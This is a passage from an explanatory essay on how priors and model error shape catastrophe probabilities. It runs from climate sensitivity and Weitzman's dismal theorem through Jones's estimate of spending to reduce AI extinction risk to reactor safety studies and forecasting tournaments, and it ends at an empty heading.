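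Frame and colleagues also thought the observations could not rule out a very sensitive climate if the oceans were absorbing a lot of heat, because the surface would then have warmed only moderately so far. Climate Audit's *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), a post on a blog critical of the IPCC, replies that the oceans would then have warmed more than the measurements allow. Better ocean data can settle this dispute, but the choice of scale is harder to settle because it is made before looking at the data.

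Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, argued that the uniform prior has unacceptable properties. Most recent studies had put the probability of a sensitivity above 6 degrees at more than 5%, and they attributed much of this to the prior. The uniform prior implies that, before looking at the data, such a sensitivity is three times as likely as not, which no climate scientist believed. Annan and Hargreaves preferred to start from earlier scientific opinion, such as a 1979 American assessment that had put sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. With assumptions they considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit was close to 4 degrees.

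A simple example reproduces the effect. Suppose a study estimates the feedback parameter at 1.33 watts per degree, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.4. The table shows the probability that sensitivity exceeds 6 degrees, before and after conditioning on this result.

| Prior | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over sensitivity, 1 to 20 degrees | 74% | 25% |
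| Uniform over sensitivity, 1 to 10 degrees | 44% | 17% |
| Uniform over the feedback parameter, same range as 1 to 20 degrees | 12% | 4.6% |
| Uniform over the feedback parameter, same range as 1 to 10 degrees | 7% | 3.8% |

A scientist with the uniform prior over sensitivity can reduce her estimate from 25% to 17% by lowering the prior's upper bound, without any change to the study. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2006) points out this problem and compares uniform priors with different bounds. The upper bound matters much less with a prior over the feedback parameter, because sensitivities between 10 and 20 degrees make up only a twentieth of that parameter's range.

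Some estimates of climate sensitivity rely on a prior without stating it. For example, a scientist may measure the feedback parameter, treat the measurement error as a probability distribution for the true value, and convert the result into a distribution for sensitivity. But the error distribution gives the probability of the measurement given the true value. Using it as the probability of the true value given the measurement assumes a uniform prior over the feedback parameter. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) shows that many informal estimates contain hidden priors of this kind. The informal results are often reasonable, but a stated prior is easier for others to examine and change.

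More recent assessments choose priors more openly and depend on them less. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence about climate processes, the historical record and the distant past. Their main calculation used a uniform prior over the feedbacks and gave a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 degrees. When they tried other assumptions, including a uniform prior over sensitivity, the upper end never rose above 5.7 degrees. That one-degree difference is small compared with the disagreement over the upper end fifteen years earlier. The IPCC also relied on several lines of evidence in 2021, when it gave a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 degrees.

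### The dismal theorem

Even a small probability of extreme warming might dominate an expected-loss calculation if the loss grows fast enough with warming. The economist Martin Weitzman argued this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called his main result the *dismal theorem*. The theorem combines assumptions about what people can learn from limited data and how bad poverty is.

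Suppose future consumption depends on a quantity that varies around a known average, and people have to estimate the size of its typical variation, or *spread*. If they knew the spread and the variation followed a normal distribution, they could almost ignore extreme outcomes, because the chance of a result at least ten spreads below the average would be less than 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>.

People who have only ten past observations do not know the spread, because those ten years may have been mild by luck when the true variation is much larger. A Bayesian allows for this by averaging normal distributions over all the possible spreads. With the prior usually chosen for an unknown spread, the result is a *Student's t-distribution*, under which the chance of being ten estimated spreads below the average is about one in a million. Statisticians call such a distribution *fat-tailed*, because the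 probability of extreme outcomes falls only as a power of their size. With *n* observations, the density at a large distance *x* from the average is roughly proportional to 1/*x*<sup>*n*+1</sup>. More observations make the tail thinner, but with any finite number it still falls as a power of *x*.

Now let *x* be the fall in the natural logarithm of consumption. Someone who consumes 1 unit today would consume e<sup>−*x*</sup> after the fall, so *x* = 0.7 roughly halves consumption and *x* = 4.6 leaves 1% of it. Weitzman used a standard family of utility functions in which each further cut hurts more than the last. In one member of this family, the utility of consuming *c* is −1/*c*, so the loss compared with today is e<sup>*x*</sup> − 1.

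The expected loss multiplies this loss by its probability density and adds up the products over all *x*. Under a normal distribution, the density falls faster than the loss grows, so the total is finite. Under a fat-tailed distribution, the loss eventually grows faster than the density falls, because an exponential outgrows any power. For example, if the density falls as 1/*x*<sup>10</sup>, the product is proportional to e<sup>*x*</sup>/*x*<sup>10</sup>, which is about 0.000002 at *x* = 10 and about 50,000 at *x* = 50, and keeps rising. The expected loss is therefore infinite, however many observations there are.

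Weitzman stated the theorem in terms of how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee themselves one more unit in the future. He put a floor under future consumption and proved that this amount grows without limit as the floor falls towards zero. He thought economists should therefore be much less confident in cost-benefit calculations that leave out or play down the extreme outcomes, but he did not conclude that society should spend everything on preventing climate change.

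### What the critics left of it

William Nordhaus, whose economic model of climate change is among the most widely used, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The utility function has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and people with such a function would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of having nothing. Nobody behaves this way, and societies accept a small risk of extinction from asteroids without spending most of their income on detecting them. Nordhaus also questioned whether the tail of climate damage is fat enough. He argued that climate change would destroy the economy only if climate sensitivity were very high, the damage from warming were very severe, and governments were unable to respond as the danger became clear.

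Robert Pindyck, another economist, argued in 2011 that the value of an extra unit of consumption has a limit, even for people close to starvation. With such a limit, the expected value stays finite even if the distribution has a fat tail. He added that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because the result depends heavily on the moderately bad outcomes.

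An invented danger shows how much the floor affects the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that consumption falls by at least 63%, which corresponds to *x* = 1, and a 95% chance that nothing happens. In the fat-tailed version, the probability that the fall exceeds *x* is 0.05/*x*<sup>3</sup>. In the thin-tailed version, it is 0.05e<sup>−(*x*² − 1)/2</sup>, which shrinks like the tail of a normal distribution. The table gives the certain cut in consumption that would be as bad as facing the danger, if utility is −1/*c*.

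| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Equivalent certain cut, thin tail | Equivalent certain cut, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 55% |
| 0.0001% | 20% | 96% |
| No floor | 20% | 100% |

With a floor of 1%, the analyst's choice of tail hardly matters. The large differences come from the lower rows, where someone who now lives on $56,000 a year would have to live on $56, then $5.60, then about 6 cents. Everyone would be dead well before consumption fell that far. The worst loss is therefore the loss of their lives, and it makes more sense to ask how much people value survival than to extend a consumption formula down to zero.

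Weitzman recognised this and tied his floor to the value people place on their lives. He argued in his defence that a floor makes the expected loss finite but leaves its size uncertain, because the size can depend heavily on the floor's value, which economists know very little about. The table supports him if the floor can take any value, but an analyst can rule out most values by considering what a person needs to stay alive.

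The fat tail also results partly from Weitzman's assumption that the spread has no upper limit. If the spread cannot exceed some maximum, however large, averaging over normal distributions gives a thin tail and a finite expected loss. The uniform prior from 1 to 20 degrees also sets a limit, because it gives zero probability to values above 20. An analyst has to justify such limits, and the observations alone may not be enough.

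These replies refute the infinite expected loss, which depends on outcomes that could not happen to anyone, but Weitzman's warning about ordinary estimates still holds. A study that reports only the most likely warming and the resulting damage may leave out most of the expected loss. The missing part depends on the tail and on the value of survival, for which there is the least data. An economist can vary the assumptions about both to see whether the recommended policy changes.

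### Spending to prevent extinction by AI

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value American regulators place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, they should be willing to pay $100,000 per person to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

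His model contains one danger and one decision. People divide their income between consumption and precautions for a period of ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. They choose the share of income, *s*, at which a little more precaution is worth exactly the consumption it displaces. The baseline counts only people alive today and gives no weight to future generations. If the risk without any spending is δ<sub>0</sub>, then the risk after spending is

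(1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*as*</sup>.

φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove at all, and *a* measures how quickly it does so. Jones calculates *a* from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. For a period of *T* years, *a* = −*T* ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93 in the baseline. The baseline values are guesses, so he also ran ten million simulations that drew most of these values from uniform priors.

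| Quantity | Baseline | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ<sub>0</sub>) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones found that, at the baseline values, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Other values also give large results.

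| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
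| Twenty years until the danger arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending can fall when it becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP eliminated 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, people could buy most of the available safety for less. In the simulations, spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

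These results did not change in later versions of the paper. Jones's March 2025 version has the same baseline, the same 8.3% and the same simulation average, but its wording is more careful. Based on a rough calculation, Jones had called spending 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal" in January, but changed this to "could be optimal" in March. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. The volume's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, give the chapter's baseline as about 16% in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. In a Stanford article by Gilson (2026), Jones repeated that the average was slightly over 8%, with about a third of scenarios at zero.

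### The break-even risk

The zeros show that the model has a break-even probability of its own. Setting the value of a little more safety equal to its cost gives the equation from which Jones calculates spending:

e<sup>*as*</sup> = *a*φδ<sub>0</sub>*v*(1 − *s*)<sup>2</sup>.

In this equation, *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones scales the value down by a quarter, to $7.5 million. Discounting at 1% a year for ten years then gives a *v* of about 122.

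Spending is zero if the right-hand side is no more than 1 when *s* is zero. At the baseline values this side is 6.93 × 0.5 × 122 × δ<sub>0</sub>, or about 423δ<sub>0</sub>, so the break-even risk is 1/423, or 0.24% over ten years. Jones also gives a simpler approximation, which replaces 6.93 with 5 and 122 with 120. This raises the break-even risk to 1/300, or 0.33%. At a risk of 0.3%, the approximation gives zero spending, while the full equation gives about 2.7% of GDP a year.

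The uniform prior from 0 to 2% puts 88% of its weight above 0.24%. That share comes from the choice of range and scale, since the prior uses no data on extinction by AI. For someone choosing a single level of spending, only the mean of δ<sub>0</sub> matters, because δ<sub>0</sub> multiplies everything else on the right-hand side. The next table keeps Jones's other baseline values and changes only the prior for the risk.

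| Prior for the ten-year risk | Mean | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10% | 5% | 32.6% |
| Uniform, 0 to 2% | 1% | 15.8% |
| Log-uniform, 0.01% to 2% | 0.38% | 5.2% |
| Log-uniform, 0.001% to 2% | 0.26% | 1.2% |
| Log-uniform, 0.0001% to 2% | 0.20% | 0 |

When Jones himself tried the higher ceiling, drawing the risk from between 0 and 10%, average spending in the simulation rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell from 33% to 13%. He did not try a prior that gives more weight to small risks. An official who does not know the order of magnitude of the risk could defend any of the last three rows of the table, where spending ranges from zero to about $1.6 trillion a year in an economy of $31 trillion.

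The simulation also assumes in each run that people know exactly how large the risk is and how well precautions work, and it finds the best level of spending for them. A government knows neither and has to pick one level for all the cases it considers possible. With the period fixed at ten years and the other priors unchanged, the equation gives about 12% of GDP for that choice. The simulation average is lower because it includes runs in which people know that spending is useless and save their money.

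### Comparing the cost with the benefit

Comparing costs with benefits casts doubt on all these percentages. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. According to the March version, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.4 years of income. The precaution therefore costs almost four times as much as the expected loss it removes.

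The discrepancy seems to come from the units. In calculating how effective spending is, Jones treats one year's GDP as a tenth of the income available in the ten-year period. He values a life in single years of consumption, but his equation uses that value alongside the ten-year income as if the units were the same. This makes safety look ten times as valuable, relative to its cost, as his figures imply. The example in his August 2025 slides leads to the same result. There, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which by his valuation is worth only about 0.3 years of income.

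Counting the cost for all ten years raises the break-even risk tenfold, from 0.24% to about 2.4%. The risk needed to justify each baseline level of spending also rises tenfold, so spending 15.8% of GDP would be right for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. At the baseline risk of 1%, people should spend nothing. In the table of priors, only the uniform prior from 0 to 10% would still justify spending, at 8.3% of GDP.

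Jones regards his range of 0 to 2% as conservative and points to a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the full cost counted, his case for large spending needs probabilities of that size, or much more effective precautions than he assumed. If it used the survey's estimates, the case would rest on them rather than on the value of life, and a reader would need to know how reliable such forecasts are.

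A more modest conclusion depends less on the prior. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion a year, on safety. That is about $2,900 per person over ten years for a population of 340 million. At $7.5 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. People who disagree about whether the total risk is 1% or 10% might still agree that a good programme could achieve that reduction.

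On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $100 billion a year would reduce a 1% risk by only about 0.01 percentage points. The first few billion dollars might achieve much more than his formula implies if researchers have neglected some simple safeguards, or much less if nobody knows what to buy. His prior gives equal weight to every level of effectiveness from 0 to 0.99, but no experiment supports that weighting. The estimate of effectiveness matters as much as the estimate of the risk, because Jones's rough figure of 1.8% of GDP is the product of an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption. If the risk were ten times lower but spending were ten times as effective, the answer would still be 1.8%.

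### The discussants' objections

In *Existential AI risk*, the comment published alongside the chapter, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should spend much more on the danger but asks whether the value of a statistical life is the right measure. Regulators use it for car and aircraft safety, where some people die and the rest survive. To apply it to extinction, Jones has to assume that everyone dying is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Society might consider extinction worse than that sum or, judging by what governments spend, less bad.

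She tests this with asteroids. The yearly chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, is about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that American planetary defence, including a spacecraft that changed an asteroid's path in 2022, has halved that risk at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Over ten years the reduction is 12 in a million, so for 340 million people the programme saves about 4,080 lives on average. The cost per life is roughly $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing.

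This comparison shows what governments do, which may not be what they should do. If $0.75 million spent on asteroids saves a life that regulators elsewhere value at ten times as much, the obvious response is to spend more. Governments have not done so, even though the probability is well founded, and Chevalier suggests that the public may have trouble judging very small probabilities. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because voters cannot easily tell whether policymakers are spending enough when the probability of disaster is "subjective and uncertain".

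Chevalier also points out that a country which reduces the risk of extinction protects other countries too, which gives them a reason to let it pay. If its precautions include limits on developing AI, the others may even increase the danger by racing ahead. Jones's model has a single decision-maker, so it includes neither response. An American government using his equation would have to lower its estimate of effectiveness to allow for how other countries might respond.

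Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a 2025 meeting. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he praises Jones for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data. He also lists reasons to distrust the survey of AI researchers, including overconfidence and the wording of its questions. Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how companies build AI. A precaution that delays useful technology also delays its benefits, which is a loss beyond the money spent. He adds that people will learn about the danger while deciding how widely to adopt AI, whereas in Jones's model they choose once.

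Lashkari also considers people who are averse to ambiguity, and offers minimizing the worst-case expected loss as an alternative rule. If they applied it to the extinction risk alone, they would act on the highest probability in Jones's range. By his equation, spending would rise from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2% if that probability were 2%, and to about 40% if it were 10%.

But the effectiveness of spending is at least as uncertain as the risk. Jones's lowest value for the share of the risk that can be removed is zero. If the set of probabilities also includes that value, the worst case is a high risk that no precaution can reduce, and an official following the rule would spend nothing on safety. Ambiguity aversion can therefore support either very high spending or none, depending on which of the unknown quantities the official replaces with a range.

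In his May 2026 slides, Jones restates his argument without answering these objections. He concedes that the simple calculation from the value of life "ignores the 'effectiveness' of mitigation", and refers readers to the paper for that.

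## What a reported catastrophe probability means

Jones's equation includes a probability of extinction, and he cites a survey to support the range he chose. Governments also often use probabilities that others have published. Figures that look alike can come from very different methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) lists the average American's yearly risk of dying in various accidents. The risk is 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning, and 1 in 5 billion for accidents at 100 nuclear reactors. The first two figures come from counts of deaths in one year, 55,791 from motor vehicles and 160 from lightning. No American commercial reactor had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity, so engineers could not count deaths and instead calculated the reactor figure from a model.

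Other published probabilities have neither a count nor a model behind them, only the judgement of people who have thought about the question.

| Basis of the figure | Example | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Breakdowns on a railway line | Count more cases, and ask whether conditions have changed |
| Model | A melted reactor core | Test the parts, and look for routes to disaster that the model leaves out |
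| Judgement | Human extinction caused by AI | Ask for the reasons, and look at the forecasters' record on similar questions |

Probabilities that come from counts or models also depend partly on judgment. An insurer who counts fires has to judge which buildings are alike, and an engineer who models a reactor has to guess some of the inputs.

### The reactor study and its critics

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the reactor study. American commercial plants had by then run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) without melting their fuel. The team could not rely on this record to estimate the probability of a meltdown, because the record would be almost as likely if that probability were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year as if it were 1 in a million.

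Rasmussen's team therefore broke the accident into parts. An *event tree* starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* works backwards from the failure of a system to the failures of pumps, valves and people that could cause it. Many of these small failures happen often enough to count. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails on 1 occasion in 100. If the two failures are independent, this route leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up the routes it had found and estimated a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to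 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

The Commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review this work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the probability of a melted core was too high or too low. Some errors made reactors look too safe, such as the poor treatment of single events that disable several safeguards at once. Other errors made reactors look too dangerous. For example, the original team had given operators no credit for improvising, although operators had done so during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues could not weigh these errors against each other, but they were sure that the uncertainty in the probability was larger than a factor of five. The original team had also studied only two reactors in detail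 and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues gave the example of control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is (10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>−12</sup>. If 1 in 100 of those single-rod failures also involves the other two rods, the probability is 10<sup>−6</sup>. The team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 10<sup>−9</sup>. The ordinary mean is about 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They would rather have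 published reasonably narrow bounds than a single number.

Analysts who worked for the industry were less critical. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, cites the Electric Power Research Institute's view that the bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. So even analysts who thought reactors were safer than Rasmussen did could find him far too sure of his figure.

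The estimate was tested in March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted, although very little radioactivity escaped. By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melting in that time was about 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the stated range, it was about 10%. One accident cannot establish a rate, but this one favours the view that the estimate was too low over the view that it was too high.

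The accident also supports the study in one respect, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important routes to a melted core. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was not giving these routes enough attention. They thought the method was much better at comparing routes than at giving an absolute probability, and recommended using it more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now gives the method a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

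### When the argument may be wrong

Error bounds usually cover doubt about a model's inputs. They don't cover the chance that the engineers forgot a route to disaster or that someone misplaced a decimal point. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this problem of *model error* in a short formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

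P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A published figure gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe *if* the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at 1 in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then contributes about 10<sup>−9</sup> to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or 10<sup>−6</sup>. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

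| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if the risk is then 1 in 10 | Total if the risk is then 1 in 1,000 | Total if the risk is then 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

The report's own figure of 1 in a billion has almost no effect on the first two columns of totals. A larger figure would matter more. For example, if a sound argument puts the probability at 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes the answer.

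Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Sometimes the mistake is in the theory. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. Sometimes the theory is right but the model is incomplete. In 1954 American physicists tested a bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. Other mistakes are simple slips, such as the mixture of imperial and metric units that destroyed a NASA Mars spacecraft in 1999.

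The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate than the risk of catastrophe if there is one, and both estimates must use the same definition of a flaw. Most retracted papers are not wrong by a factor of a thousand, and a report with a flawed step can still reach the right conclusion. If every slip counts as a flaw, the estimate of the remaining risk should therefore be low. Counting only flaws that would overturn the conclusion makes the remaining risk higher, but such flaws are rarer. Both estimates are judgements, so the resulting probability of catastrophe depends mostly on opinion, even if the original figure seemed to come from physics.

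Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some critics feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the chance that a collider on Long Island would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far above the risk the physicists had calculated. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument left out the fact that only survivors could make it. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, this omission was hardly a flaw, and the published correction was mistaken.

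For the larger collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues asked how small the second term would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the world had 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments were flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that claim would need a further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist at a conference put the danger from black holes below 10<sup>−40</sup>. If only one such argument in a million is flawed, and a flaw leaves a risk of one in a billion, the total risk is still 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is 10<sup>25</sup> times his figure.

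Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it is safe, but they say that not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that it is right still raises the overall probability of catastrophe to about 1 in 10 million.

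Independent arguments can reduce model error. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes made by the Geneva collider would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones in nature. If they were both stable and neutral, such black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails. Checking one calculation ten times would catch slips but not a false assumption in the calculation itself.

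### Probabilities from a panel of forecasters

Nobody has a model of human extinction by AI that experts accept, so the published probabilities are judgements. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

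| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

To use these figures in Jones's model, an official has to convert them to a ten-year period. If the risk is constant from the end of 2022 to the end of 2100, a 3% risk over 78 years is

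1 − 0.97<sup>10/78</sup> ≈ 0.39%

per decade, and 0.38% becomes about 0.05%. Jones's equation has a break-even risk of 0.24%, so as he published it the experts' median would justify spending and the superforecasters' median would not. If the official counts the cost for all ten years, the break-even risk is about 2.4% and neither median justifies it. But the risk may not be constant. If the experts expect nearly all of the danger to fall in one decade, the figure for that decade is close to 3%, which is above both thresholds.

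### Whether governments should use such figures

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates, though they do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to companies using the results. Their objection is political as well as statistical. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and in a liberal democracy that justification should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasters, who would have to supply the justification, cannot do so.

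Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of supporting a probability. Insurers can use past cases, but no past case resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can model asteroid risk because they have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can calculate from physics and nuclear test data how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. No similar model exists for technology and government. That leaves judgement, and the forecasters' written explanations in a forecasting tournament contained much the same speculation anyone might offer. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' numbers.

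Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's skill at predicting elections is no evidence that she can predict extinction, and that records can't reveal exaggerated small risks anyway. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that the truthful forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, she would need about a trillion. The two forecasters differ on only 1 event in 100, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck easily outweighs the difference.

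These numbers are so large partly because the calculation has the forecasters predict different events, so one may get easier questions. If both predict the same events, most of that luck cancels, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. Testing only the small probabilities takes even fewer. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. A few hundred suitable questions could therefore reveal a habit of turning one in a million into 1%, which Narayanan and Kapoor call undetectable. Their other point still holds, because someone who is well calibrated about rare bankruptcies or floods may exaggerate the risk of extinction.

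Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much to lower the estimates. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think those who want restrictions have the burden of proof. Like Cowen's agnosticism, that premise is about politics, not the probability.

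*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by contrast, defends using weak probability estimates. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers commonly have to derive imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' opinions, and the article argues that there is no alternative, because doing nothing also has consequences. Bayesians make the same argument against refusing to name a number.

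Without numbers, people have to describe the risk in words, which are harder to compare. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor take experts' bewildered reaction as evidence that people read the same number in very different ways. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she meant 15%, which may or may not be a good estimate. Forecasters who give a number can also state in advance how a particular event would change it, as Blee-Goldman proposes, which makes it easier to see later who was surprised.

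Narayanan and Kapoor answer the claim that governments can't avoid choosing by recommending policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Governments can adopt such policies without settling the dispute over the probability, because the break-even probability is close to zero. Expensive policies are harder to decide on, because their break-even probability lies inside the range. Among these, Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise it. The reader added that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

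### Mean and median

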